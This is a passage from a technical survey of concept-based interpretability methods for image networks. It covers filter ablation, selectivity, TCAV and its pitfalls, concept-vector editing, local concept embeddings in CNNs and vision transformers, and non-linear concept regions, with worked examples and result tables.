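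For example, suppose one filter responds with 1 to a necktie and another with 1 to a beard, and both respond with 0 otherwise. Half the people wear ties, and 60% of those with a tie have a beard, compared with 10% of the others. The pattern for "necktie" is the difference between the average activations with and without a tie, which is 1 for the tie filter and $0.6-0.1=0.5$ for the beard filter. The pattern for "beard" is about (0.55, 1). The two vectors have a cosine of 0.82 even though ties and beards activate separate filters. A classifier could find ties with the weights (1, 0). Patterns avoid giving weight to background that a classifier needs to cancel, but they do give weight to concepts that merely occur alongside the one of interest.

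Erogullari and colleagues reduce the overlap by fitting all the vectors together and penalising every pair that isn't perpendicular. If the rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pattern}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert^2$$

The entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between all pairs of concept vectors, so the penalty, whose strength is set by $\alpha$, is zero when every pair is perpendicular. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the penalty made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular but usually slightly lowered their average AUC, which measures how well they separate images with a concept from those without it. For VGG-16 on CelebA, moderate values of $\alpha$ improved the average, and very large values reduced it sharply. The effect varied by concept, with "pale skin" gaining most and "young" losing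 most.

The perpendicular vectors also isolated concepts better when the researchers used them to edit pictures. Adding the original "necktie" vector inside an image generator produced a tie, but also moustaches and glasses. The perpendicular version added the tie and changed the rest of the face much less. These are selected pictures, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

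A penalty that forces concept vectors to be perpendicular would hide real similarities, such as filters that beards and moustaches may share. Once all the cosines are close to zero, a list of nearest neighbours is uninformative. The method also needs many more filters than concepts. AlexNet's conv5 allows at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but Broden has 1,197 concepts. For larger sets, Erogullari and colleagues offer a version that puts extra weight on chosen pairs, but the researcher then has to decide which similarities are artifacts of the photographs.

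## Does the network use what a filter or combination detects?

A filter or a weighted combination of filters can mark every dog in a set of photographs without affecting the network's answer. Suppose a layer has two filters with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the rest of the network computes its score for "dog" as $3a_1 + 0a_2$. Even if filter 2 outlined dogs perfectly, setting its activation to zero would not change the score.

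IoU and probe accuracy depend only on a layer's activations and the labels, so they can't show whether the network uses what a filter or combination detects. Replacing the weights in every later layer of AlexNet with random numbers would not change any of the scores for conv5. A high score for "dog" shows that information about dogs is available in the layer. To find out whether the network's output depends on that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

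### Coactivation and functional role

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben turns this into a philosophical objection to Network Dissection, which tests only whether part of a model is active when a concept is present (coactivation). He argues that the part represents the concept only if it passes this test and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it could do before.

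These conditions don't rule out combinations of filters, because Freiesleben allows a "part" to consist of other parts. His doubts concern single units. Removing one filter usually does a network little harm, so he expects that removing all of ResNet's 37 airplane-detecting filters would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. But studies that remove several filters at once show that the effect of removing a group can't be inferred from the effect of removing one of its members.

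Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers in the field often assume, without checking, that a striking property of a single neuron matters for what the network does.

### Removing one filter

The simplest check is ablation, which means switching off a filter and measuring what the network can no longer do. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used it to test whether the most selective filters are the most important. They measured how strongly a filter prefers one of the network's output classes with a selectivity index:

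$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores $(3-1)/(3+1)=0.5$. A filter that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then set one filter at a time to zero at every position and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the error less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers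 showed no correlation. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective filters were also no more important than the others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as fur or wheels, and they say their results may not carry over to concepts. A filter can detect fur very well and still have a low class selectivity index, because many classes of animal activate it.

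Their measure of damage also averaged over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed how much that average can hide. They removed single filters from AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured the accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, one conv5 filter responded to beds:

| | Change in accuracy after removing the bed filter |
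|---|---|
| All 365 classes | 50.6% to 50.4% |
| Youth hostel | down 23 points |
| Bedroom | down 15 points |

Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only $50/365\approx 0.14$ points. Removing any single filter in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the conv5 filters, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

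The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will be partly due to chance. Each class had 200 test images, however, so a drop of 10 percentage points means 20 more mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, using the kind of rotation that Bau and colleagues used to test whether filters are special. Removing a filter usually lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did.

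In their data, as in earlier work, more selective filters tend to matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a filter is, the greater the loss of accuracy on the worst-affected class. A filter's best IoU with any Broden concept also predicts this loss, though less well than selectivity does, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" contributes to several classes.

A filter's concept scores still helped predict which class would be worst affected. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the filter's IoU with every concept, using three AlexNets for training and two others, which had started from different random weights, for testing. The classifier was right for 38.7% of filters, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. This shows a statistical link across filters between what a filter detects and what the network uses it for,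 but it does not validate any particular label.

### How duplicates hide a filter's importance

Suppose two filters each output 1 for images of dogs and 0 for all other images, and the network labels an image "dog" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either filter leaves a sum of 1 for dog images, so the label stays the same. Removing both leaves a sum of 0, and the network misses every dog. Removing the filters one at a time would therefore make both seem useless, even though the label depends entirely on the pair.

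*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units stored some of the same features, which made the network more robust to damage. Even after removing about 80% of the filters in the most important layers, the researchers could restore performance to within 4 percentage points of its original level. So if removing one filter has little effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use what the filter detects.

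Removing filters in groups avoids much of this problem. Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 filters from the scene-trained AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, from a starting accuracy of around 50%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters made almost no difference.

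In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16. They removed each filter in turn and ranked the filters by how much this reduced the network's ability to tell one class of scene from all the others. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing sets of filters. For "ski resort", the four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

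| Filters | "Ski resort" against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important filters lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 and removing the rest lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. So this network relies on a small set of filters to recognize any one kind of scene. The filters important to the most classes also tended to match a concept best.

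Ablation tests what information the trained network uses, which can be much less than the layer contains. A score near 50% therefore doesn't mean that the other 492 filters contain no information about ski resorts. A network that never predicted "ski resort" would also score 50%, because it would be wrong about every ski resort and right about everything else. A linear probe trained on the remaining filters might still find the ski resorts.

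These results make Freiesleben's prediction about the 37 airplane filters hard to accept, but they don't refute it, because both studies chose filters by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels. The prediction is also hard to test, because the ResNet in which "airplane" is the most common filter label was trained to classify scenes and has no "airplane" class. A test would have to measure the loss of accuracy on classes such as "runway" and "hangar", or in a probe for airplanes in a later layer.

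Image generators allow a more direct test, because the concept itself appears in the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues selected the filters that matched trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 of them eliminated more than half of the tree area in the pictures and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door filters added doors where a door made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, so the effect of these filters depends on what else the network is generating. These results nearly meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, though for groups of filters rather than single ones.

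### Training a network without selective filters

Ablation cannot show whether a network needs selective filters in the first place, because it damages a network that has already learned to rely on the filters it has. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead. They added the average selectivity index, $\mu_{SI}$, to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

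A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective filters, and a positive one rewards them. These are the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |
| 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

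Making the filters less selective improved accuracy at first, and making them more selective reduced it sharply. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A network can therefore classify images well with few class-selective filters.

The networks might have kept the same selectivity in weighted combinations of filters, which the penalty did not apply to. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for its most selective combinations. In most layers, these became less selective as the penalty increased, but in the last two convolutional layers they stayed about as selective as in an ordinary network. Most studies look for object detectors in these late layers, where the penalty seems to have moved selectivity from single filters into combinations.

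The experiment shows that selective filters are unnecessary, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it learns. Like the earlier work by Morcos and colleagues, the experiment also concerns selectivity for classes, so it provides little evidence about detectors of parts and materials that many classes share.

### Measuring sensitivity along a concept vector

Researchers can test a combination by moving the activations along its vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Their vector $\mathbf{v}$ for a concept such as stripes consists of a linear classifier's weights, scaled to length 1. They calculate how a very small step along $\mathbf{v}$ would change the network's score $h_k$ for a class $k$, such as "zebra":

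$$S_{c,k}(\mathbf{x})=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(\mathbf{a}+\epsilon\mathbf{v})-h_k(\mathbf{a})}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(\mathbf{a})\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

$S$ is a directional derivative. The gradient $\nabla h_k(\mathbf{a})$ gives how fast the class score rises with each activation for image $\mathbf{x}$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the vector for "striped" is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Four pictures of zebras might give these results:

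| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

A step of 0.01 along the vector would raise the first picture's zebra score by about 0.02. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Even a random set of images yields a vector, so a high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Using this test on GoogLeNet, they rejected "dotted" for the class "zebra" despite its high score, and kept "striped". Other researchers compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random images alone.

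Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others, so each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network used the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers they relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable.

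### When the sensitivity score misleads

The TCAV score measures how often the sensitivity is positive but ignores its size. In the zebra example, a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 2.0. The problem is worst when the rest of the network is just a weighted sum, because the gradient is then the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1. This happens after the last block of a ResNet, where the network averages the activation maps and weights the averages. Stripes could then get a score of 1 for "zebra" even if their effect were negligible.

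This may explain a surprising result from Pahde and colleagues. They trained networks on computer-generated birds of ten classes, each defined by one body part, so that the networks had to use that part. They then measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, vectors made from activation patterns reached the maximum distance of 0.5, while the weights of linear classifiers did not. In ResNet18, every type of vector reached the maximum, even though the concepts were poorly localised there. If every score has to be 0 or 1, every vector reaches the maximum, including one with the wrong sign.

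The result also depends on whether the vector points in the right direction. Pahde and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the network's output is $a_1-a_2$ and the concept adds equally to both activations. The concept's direction is $(1,\,1)$, so the sensitivity is $1-1=0$ and the concept has no effect on the output. But classifier weights can also pick up background and noise. Weights of $(2,\,1)$ would give a sensitivity of 1 and a TCAV score of 1, while weights of $(1,\,2)$ would give a sensitivity of −1 and a TCAV score of 0.

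Concepts that occur together cause similar errors. *Explaining Explainability* tested networks on artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes. When colour and shape were unrelated, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for the class "striped triangles" in several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes in the training images, "red" got a high score too, because its vector had come to resemble the one for "triangle". The network probably wasn't using the colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle.

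The same study found that scores from different layers can contradict each other. The vectors for "cross" detected crosses with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested. But for the class "solid red squares", a cross seemed to count in favour of the class in one layer and against it in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, only 2.1% of the concept and class pairs were split evenly between positive and negative layers, but 14% disagreed substantially across layers. *Explaining Explainability* therefore recommends testing several layers.

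### Removing, adding and swapping directions

A derivative describes only a very small step. To test a larger change, researchers can remove a concept vector's whole contribution. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the vector:

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

When $\mathbf{v}$ has a 1 for one filter and 0 for the rest, removing its direction sets that filter's activation to zero, so single-filter ablation is a special case. Removing a combination can handle duplicate filters better. If two identical filters both respond to dogs with 1, then $\mathbf{a}=(1,\,1)$, and subtracting the part along $(0.71,\,0.71)$ leaves $(0,\,0)$. The vector $(1,\,0)$ detects dogs equally well, but removing it leaves filter 2 unchanged. Ablating two equally accurate vectors can therefore lead to opposite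 conclusions about whether the network uses a concept.

The subtraction can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. With $\mathbf{v}=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\mathbf{a}=(4,\,2)$, the component of $\mathbf{a}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ is 4, and removing it leaves $(1.6,\,-1.2)$. A ReLU cannot output $-1.2$, so the later layers may fail because the input is abnormal and not because the concept is missing. Comparing the result with what happens when random directions of similar strength are removed helps to separate these two causes.

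Activation patching reduces this problem by using values from real images. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers save an activation from one image and insert it while the network processes another. If the network then switches its answer to "vacuum cleaner", the paper concludes that the inserted activation drives that answer. However, the activation may carry much more than one concept.

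*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) exchanges one concept for another in models that process images and text. It removes the part of each activation along concept A's vector and adds the same amount along concept B's:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)\mathbf{v}_A+(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)\mathbf{v}_B$$

If the model reports B in a picture of A after the edit, the two vectors together affect what it reports. Scaling the edit to the original activation keeps it from being much stronger than the concept was. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) added concepts to chosen regions of generated pictures and found that the same strength did not work well for different objects, so it scaled each change to the size of the activations at that position.

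For edits of this kind, the vector that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to add. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes a decoding direction $\mathbf{w}$, which detects a concept in the activations, from an encoding direction $\mathbf{s}$, along which the network adds the concept to the activations. Net2Vec's weights are a decoding direction, while an activation pattern estimates an encoding direction. In the earlier example of dogs in grass, a step along the weights $(1,\,-1)$ would both add dog and remove grass, so a change in the output could come from either. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the decoding direction to find where a concept is, and the encoding direction to test how much the prediction depends on it. They count the influence as significant only if it exceeds that of random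 directions.

The choice of direction also mattered when Pahde and colleagues retrained EfficientNet-B0 to ignore brightness, a misleading clue to age in their hand X-rays. Retraining with the pattern vector raised accuracy on brightened images from 0.46 to 0.61, while retraining with classifier weights raised it to at most 0.50. The pattern vector also lowered accuracy on normal images from 0.79 to 0.74, so its direction probably included something useful besides brightness.

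*TraCE* (2026) tested a video model that classifies using named concepts on 572 clips in which the direction of movement matters. Removing concepts for the correct direction lowered accuracy by 24.2 percentage points and turned 30.1% of the correct answers into errors. Removing concepts for the opposite direction, or random concepts, did not lower accuracy and changed fewer than 4% of correct answers. The test sometimes left other concepts for the correct direction active, so it may understate how much the model depended on these concepts.

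*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrected concept values instead of removing them. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, while the same corrections with the concepts shuffled gave 81.1%. On a set of bird photographs, correct edits gave 83.2% and shuffled ones 53.5%. These differences show that the meaning of the concepts mattered, not just the size of the change. But these models are built with a concept layer, so they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary convolutional network depends on a vector fitted afterwards.

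### Which causal claims the methods support

To show that a network uses its dog filters to recognise dogs, a study would have to select filters by how well they match dogs and remove them together. The network should then get worse at recognising dogs but not cats, and removing equally active filters with other labels should harm dog recognition less. Testing a concept vector requires the same kind of comparison with other directions. Most of the methods above provide only part of this evidence.

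| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IoU or probe accuracy | The layer contains information about the concept | Whether later layers use it |
| Removing one filter | The trained network relies on that filter for the affected classes | Whether the filter's label explains the effect; no effect may only mean that it has duplicates |
| Removing a set of filters | The network relies on the set | Which concept matters, if the researchers chose the filters by damage |
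| Training against selectivity | A network can work well without class-selective filters | Whether ordinary networks use theirs |
| TCAV | A tiny step along the vector tends to raise the class score | How large the effect is, and whether the vector contains only that concept |
| Removing a direction | The output depends on that direction | Whether unnatural activations caused the damage; no effect may mean that other directions carry the concept |
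| Adding or swapping directions | The change is enough to alter the output | Whether the network normally relies on that direction |

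## Is one vector per concept enough in newer networks?

Net2Vec assumes that one vector of weights can mark a concept in every picture. If a network detects nearby cars by their wheels and windows, and distant ones by their outlines against a road, a single vector for "car" has to be a compromise between the two. Mikriukov and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting a separate vector to each image, called a local concept embedding, and studying how a concept's vectors are distributed. They also extended the comparison with single filters, previously made on AlexNet and its contemporaries, to six newer networks, three of which use transformers.

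### A vector for each image

The model is close to Net2Vec's, but it uses raw activations without cutoffs:

$$M(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{v})=\sigma\Big(\mathrm{resize}\Big(\sum_k v_k A_k(\mathbf{x})\Big)\Big)$$

The vector, like Net2Vec's, has no bias. Mikriukov and colleagues resize the maps and labels to 100 by 100 positions and keep Net2Vec's loss without logarithms, but the size weighting $\alpha$ depends on how much of that one picture the concept fills. The weights start at 0, and an optimiser adjusts them for 50 rounds.

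The first step shows what such a vector captures. When all the weights are 0, the output is one half everywhere, and the size weighting gives the object and its surroundings equal influence. The pull on each weight is then

$$\Delta v_k \;\propto\; \overline{A_k}^{\text{ on the object}}-\overline{A_k}^{\text{ elsewhere}}$$

where the bars stand for averages over positions. A filter that is more active on the object gains weight, and one that is more active on the background loses it. Later steps correct the positions that the mask still gets wrong.

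Suppose a layer has four filters that respond with 1 to dogs, cats, grass and sofas respectively, and with 0 to everything else. The differences in average activation are:

| Picture | Dog filter | Cat filter | Grass filter | Sofa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog on a sofa | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The vector for the dog on a sofa is a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from both the other dog's vector and the cat's. Yet the single vector (1, 0, 0, 0) detects the dog in both pictures. The local vectors for a concept can therefore vary a lot, and mix with those of other concepts, even when one vector would be enough to detect it.

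Mikriukov and colleagues use this sensitivity to surroundings in image search. Given a cat beside a monitor, the search mostly returned other cats near monitors or laptops. It also returned people skiing when given people playing baseball.

### Turning patches into maps

A vision transformer has no convolutional activation maps to weight. ViT-B-16, the version tested here, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and represents each with 768 numbers. Its layers use attention, which lets each patch take in information from any other.

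To apply Net2Vec, Mikriukov and colleagues put the patches back in their original places. The first number of every patch forms the first map, the second number forms the second map, and so on. With four patches of three numbers each, the rearrangement looks like this:

| Patch | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Top left | 2, 0, 1 |
| Top right | 5, 1, 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 3, 2 |
| Bottom right | 1, 4, 0 |

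$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

ViT yields 768 maps of 14 by 14 positions, and the method treats each map as a filter. It drops the class token, an extra entry that does not correspond to any patch. Positions in the maps match places in the image only approximately, because attention can carry information about a dog into a patch that shows only grass.

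### Six networks compared

The main comparison uses 3,212 labelled regions from MS COCO, covering people, vehicles and animals. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional classifiers, and YOLOv5 is a convolutional object detector. ViT and SWIN are transformer classifiers, and DETR is a detector that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50. These are the average IoU scores for the last layer tested in each network:

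| Network | Best single filter | Net2Vec, 16 filters | Full Net2Vec | Image's own vector | Group average | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| SWIN | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
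| DETR | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The last two columns use averages of local vectors, either within a group of similar vectors or over the whole concept. The scores are individual IoUs averaged over images, so they are not comparable with Net2Vec's original set IoU.

Full Net2Vec scored 2.3 to 2.8 times as high as the best single filter. It also beat the 16-filter version in all 17 layers compared. The single filter scored lowest of the three methods in every layer except ViT's middle layer, where it scored 0.22 and the 16-filter version scored 0.19.

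The single filter was at a serious disadvantage, however. Mikriukov and colleagues applied the sigmoid to its activations and thresholded the result at 0.5, so the filter marked every position where its activation was positive. Network Dissection would have marked only the top 0.5% of activations. A filter that is positive at half of all positions therefore marks a hundred times as many positions as it would under Network Dissection.

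A filter like that can score about 0.2 without detecting anything. If a concept covers a share $p$ of the picture and the filter marks a random half, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5+p-0.5\,p}=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

which is 0.2 when the object fills a quarter of the picture. Many objects in MS COCO are smaller than that, so the chosen filters probably do detect something. But the comparison doesn't show how well a single filter would do with the original cutoff, or with one fitted to each concept.

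The 16-filter version may also have been at a disadvantage. Mikriukov and colleagues describe it as Net2Vec with all but the 16 largest contributions set to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi relearned the weights of the filters they kept. In ViT, the first method would mean deleting 752 of 768 weights without adjusting the rest. That may explain why 16 filters did so much worse than the full set here, even though 16 was the best number for objects in AlexNet.

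Scores for vectors fitted to a single image need even more caution, because each vector is tested on that same image. In ViT, each vector has 768 weights to fit 196 positions, enough to reproduce almost any mask on the grid, even a random one. Mikriukov and colleagues use these scores only as an upper limit for the averaged vectors.

The group averages are a better test of whether one vector is enough. They scored 0.01 to 0.16 higher than full Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 layers, but lower in the last layer of all three transformer-based networks. The gain from using several vectors is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Each image was scored with the group vector that matched it best, and an image's group depends on its own vector, which can't be fitted without the labelled mask. Mikriukov and colleagues also describe no separate test images.

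### Near cars, far cars and trucks

Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the local vectors by repeatedly merging the most similar sets, which produces a tree. For "car", the branches in YOLOv5 and DETR corresponded to near, middle-distance and far cars. The four classifiers had branches only for near and middle-distance cars. They learned from ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one prominent object, and their late layers have coarse grids, so distant cars may have little effect on the activations there. The vectors for "person" formed groups by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing.

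Refitting Net2Vec on random subsets would not reveal such groups. If 10 of 100 car pictures show distant cars, a random sample of 10 pictures has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including at least 7 of them.

The number of groups depends partly on where the researchers chose to cut the tree. The groups also do not prove that the network represents near and far cars separately, because distant cars have different surroundings, which is enough to change a local vector. Schwalbe's separate vectors for people of different apparent sizes were very similar in the best layers.

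Some concepts also overlap. Mikriukov and colleagues measure a concept's separation as the smallest distance from any of its vectors to a vector of another concept, divided by the average distance among its own vectors. The ranges cover one layer in each of the six networks:

| Concept | Separation |
|---|---|
| Truck | 0.04–0.12 |
| Car | 0.05–0.14 |
| Bus | 0.07–0.15 |
| Cat | 0.07–0.22 |
| Zebra | 0.36–0.78 |
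| Capybara | 0.35–0.74 |

Capybaras were separate from the other concepts, although none of the networks had trained on them. Cars, buses and trucks overlapped in every network, partly because of the labels. Some regions are labelled both "car" and "truck", and "truck" covers vans, pickups and articulated lorries. Because the measure uses the smallest distance, a single region with two labels can bring the measure close to zero.

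Cluster purity is less sensitive to a few bad labels. It is the share of vectors in a cluster that belong to the cluster's most common concept, averaged over all clusters in proportion to their size. Random clusters of 19 equally common concepts would have a purity approaching 0.05 as they grew larger. The table sets purity on MS COCO beside the scores of full Net2Vec:

| Network | Purity, deep layer | Purity, last layer | Net2Vec IoU, deep layer | Net2Vec IoU, last layer |
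|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ViT | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Purity was higher on PASCAL VOC, which has simpler scenes, and reached 0.72 in SWIN's last layer. Mikriukov and colleagues take the mixed clusters as evidence that single vectors oversimplify how networks represent concepts. But in DETR, one vector per concept worked slightly better in the last layer than in the deep layer, even though purity fell by more than half between them. So mixed clusters of local vectors, like those in the dog and sofa example, don't imply that a single vector will fail.

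The vectors help find faulty data, whatever they imply about the network. The vectors farthest from the others for the same concept often came from pictures with faulty labels, such as a capybara whose mask covered only its outline, or from pictures that showed only a person's hand.

### Failures in SWIN

Many fits in SWIN failed even when the weights started at 0, but finer grids helped. These are the failure rates:

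| SWIN layer tested | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.4% | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Second | 56.8% | 24.9% | 3.4% |
| Third | 87.7% | 47.6% | 7.8% |
| Fourth | 40.4% | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Fifth | 17.3% | 6.7% | 2.1% |

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that failures occur because tiny objects disappear when the labels shrink to a coarse grid. This cannot be the main reason, because a mask that has disappeared would cause a failure in every network, and one layer of MobileNetV3 failed on only 0.1% of the images at 100 by 100.

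They also point to SWIN's design, which is a more convincing explanation for the early layers. SWIN first applies attention within small windows and merges them later, so parts of one object can start out in different windows. The same map may then carry different information in each window, and no fixed set of weights would suit all of them. The main comparison doesn't include scores for SWIN's early layers.

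### Regions instead of directions

Some arrangements of activations defeat any single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of "striped" in a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose their activations in a two-filter layer, before any ReLU, are:

| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
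| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but none can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. If $w_1a_1+w_2a_2+b$ were positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows, adding the two sums within each pair would give both $2b>0$ and $2b<0$, which is impossible.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. For any activations $\mathbf{a}$, they compare the average similarity to $N$ examples with the concept, $\mathbf{a}_i^+$, and to $N$ examples without it, $\mathbf{a}_i^-$:

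$$\rho(\mathbf{a})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \kappa(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}_i^{+})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\kappa(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}_i^{-})$$

The similarity $\kappa$ shrinks with distance. With $\kappa=e^{-\text{distance}^2}$ and one example of each animal, $\rho$ is about 0.48 for tigers and zebras and −0.48 for lions and cows. Crabbé and van der Schaar then fit a support vector classifier with this kind of similarity. The classifier needs fewer stored examples, and its boundaries can be curved.

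They tested it on small networks for handwritten digits and heartbeats, and on an Inception-v3 that recognises 200 species of birds. The regions identified concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than linear vectors did, especially in deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also computed the share of each class's examples that fell inside a concept's region, and correlated it with the share that really had the concept. They did the same with TCAV scores:

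| Data | Share inside the region | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This second comparison unfairly favours regions because a TCAV score measures sensitivity, not how many examples of the class have the concept. The right baseline would have been a linear classifier, which can also be used to count those examples.

### Several dimensions per concept

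A less drastic change is to give a concept several directions. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) arranges the options from strictest to most general: a single filter, perpendicular directions, arbitrary directions, and subspaces with any number of dimensions. Its method groups activations that share a subspace and needs no concept labels, so people have to interpret the groups afterwards.

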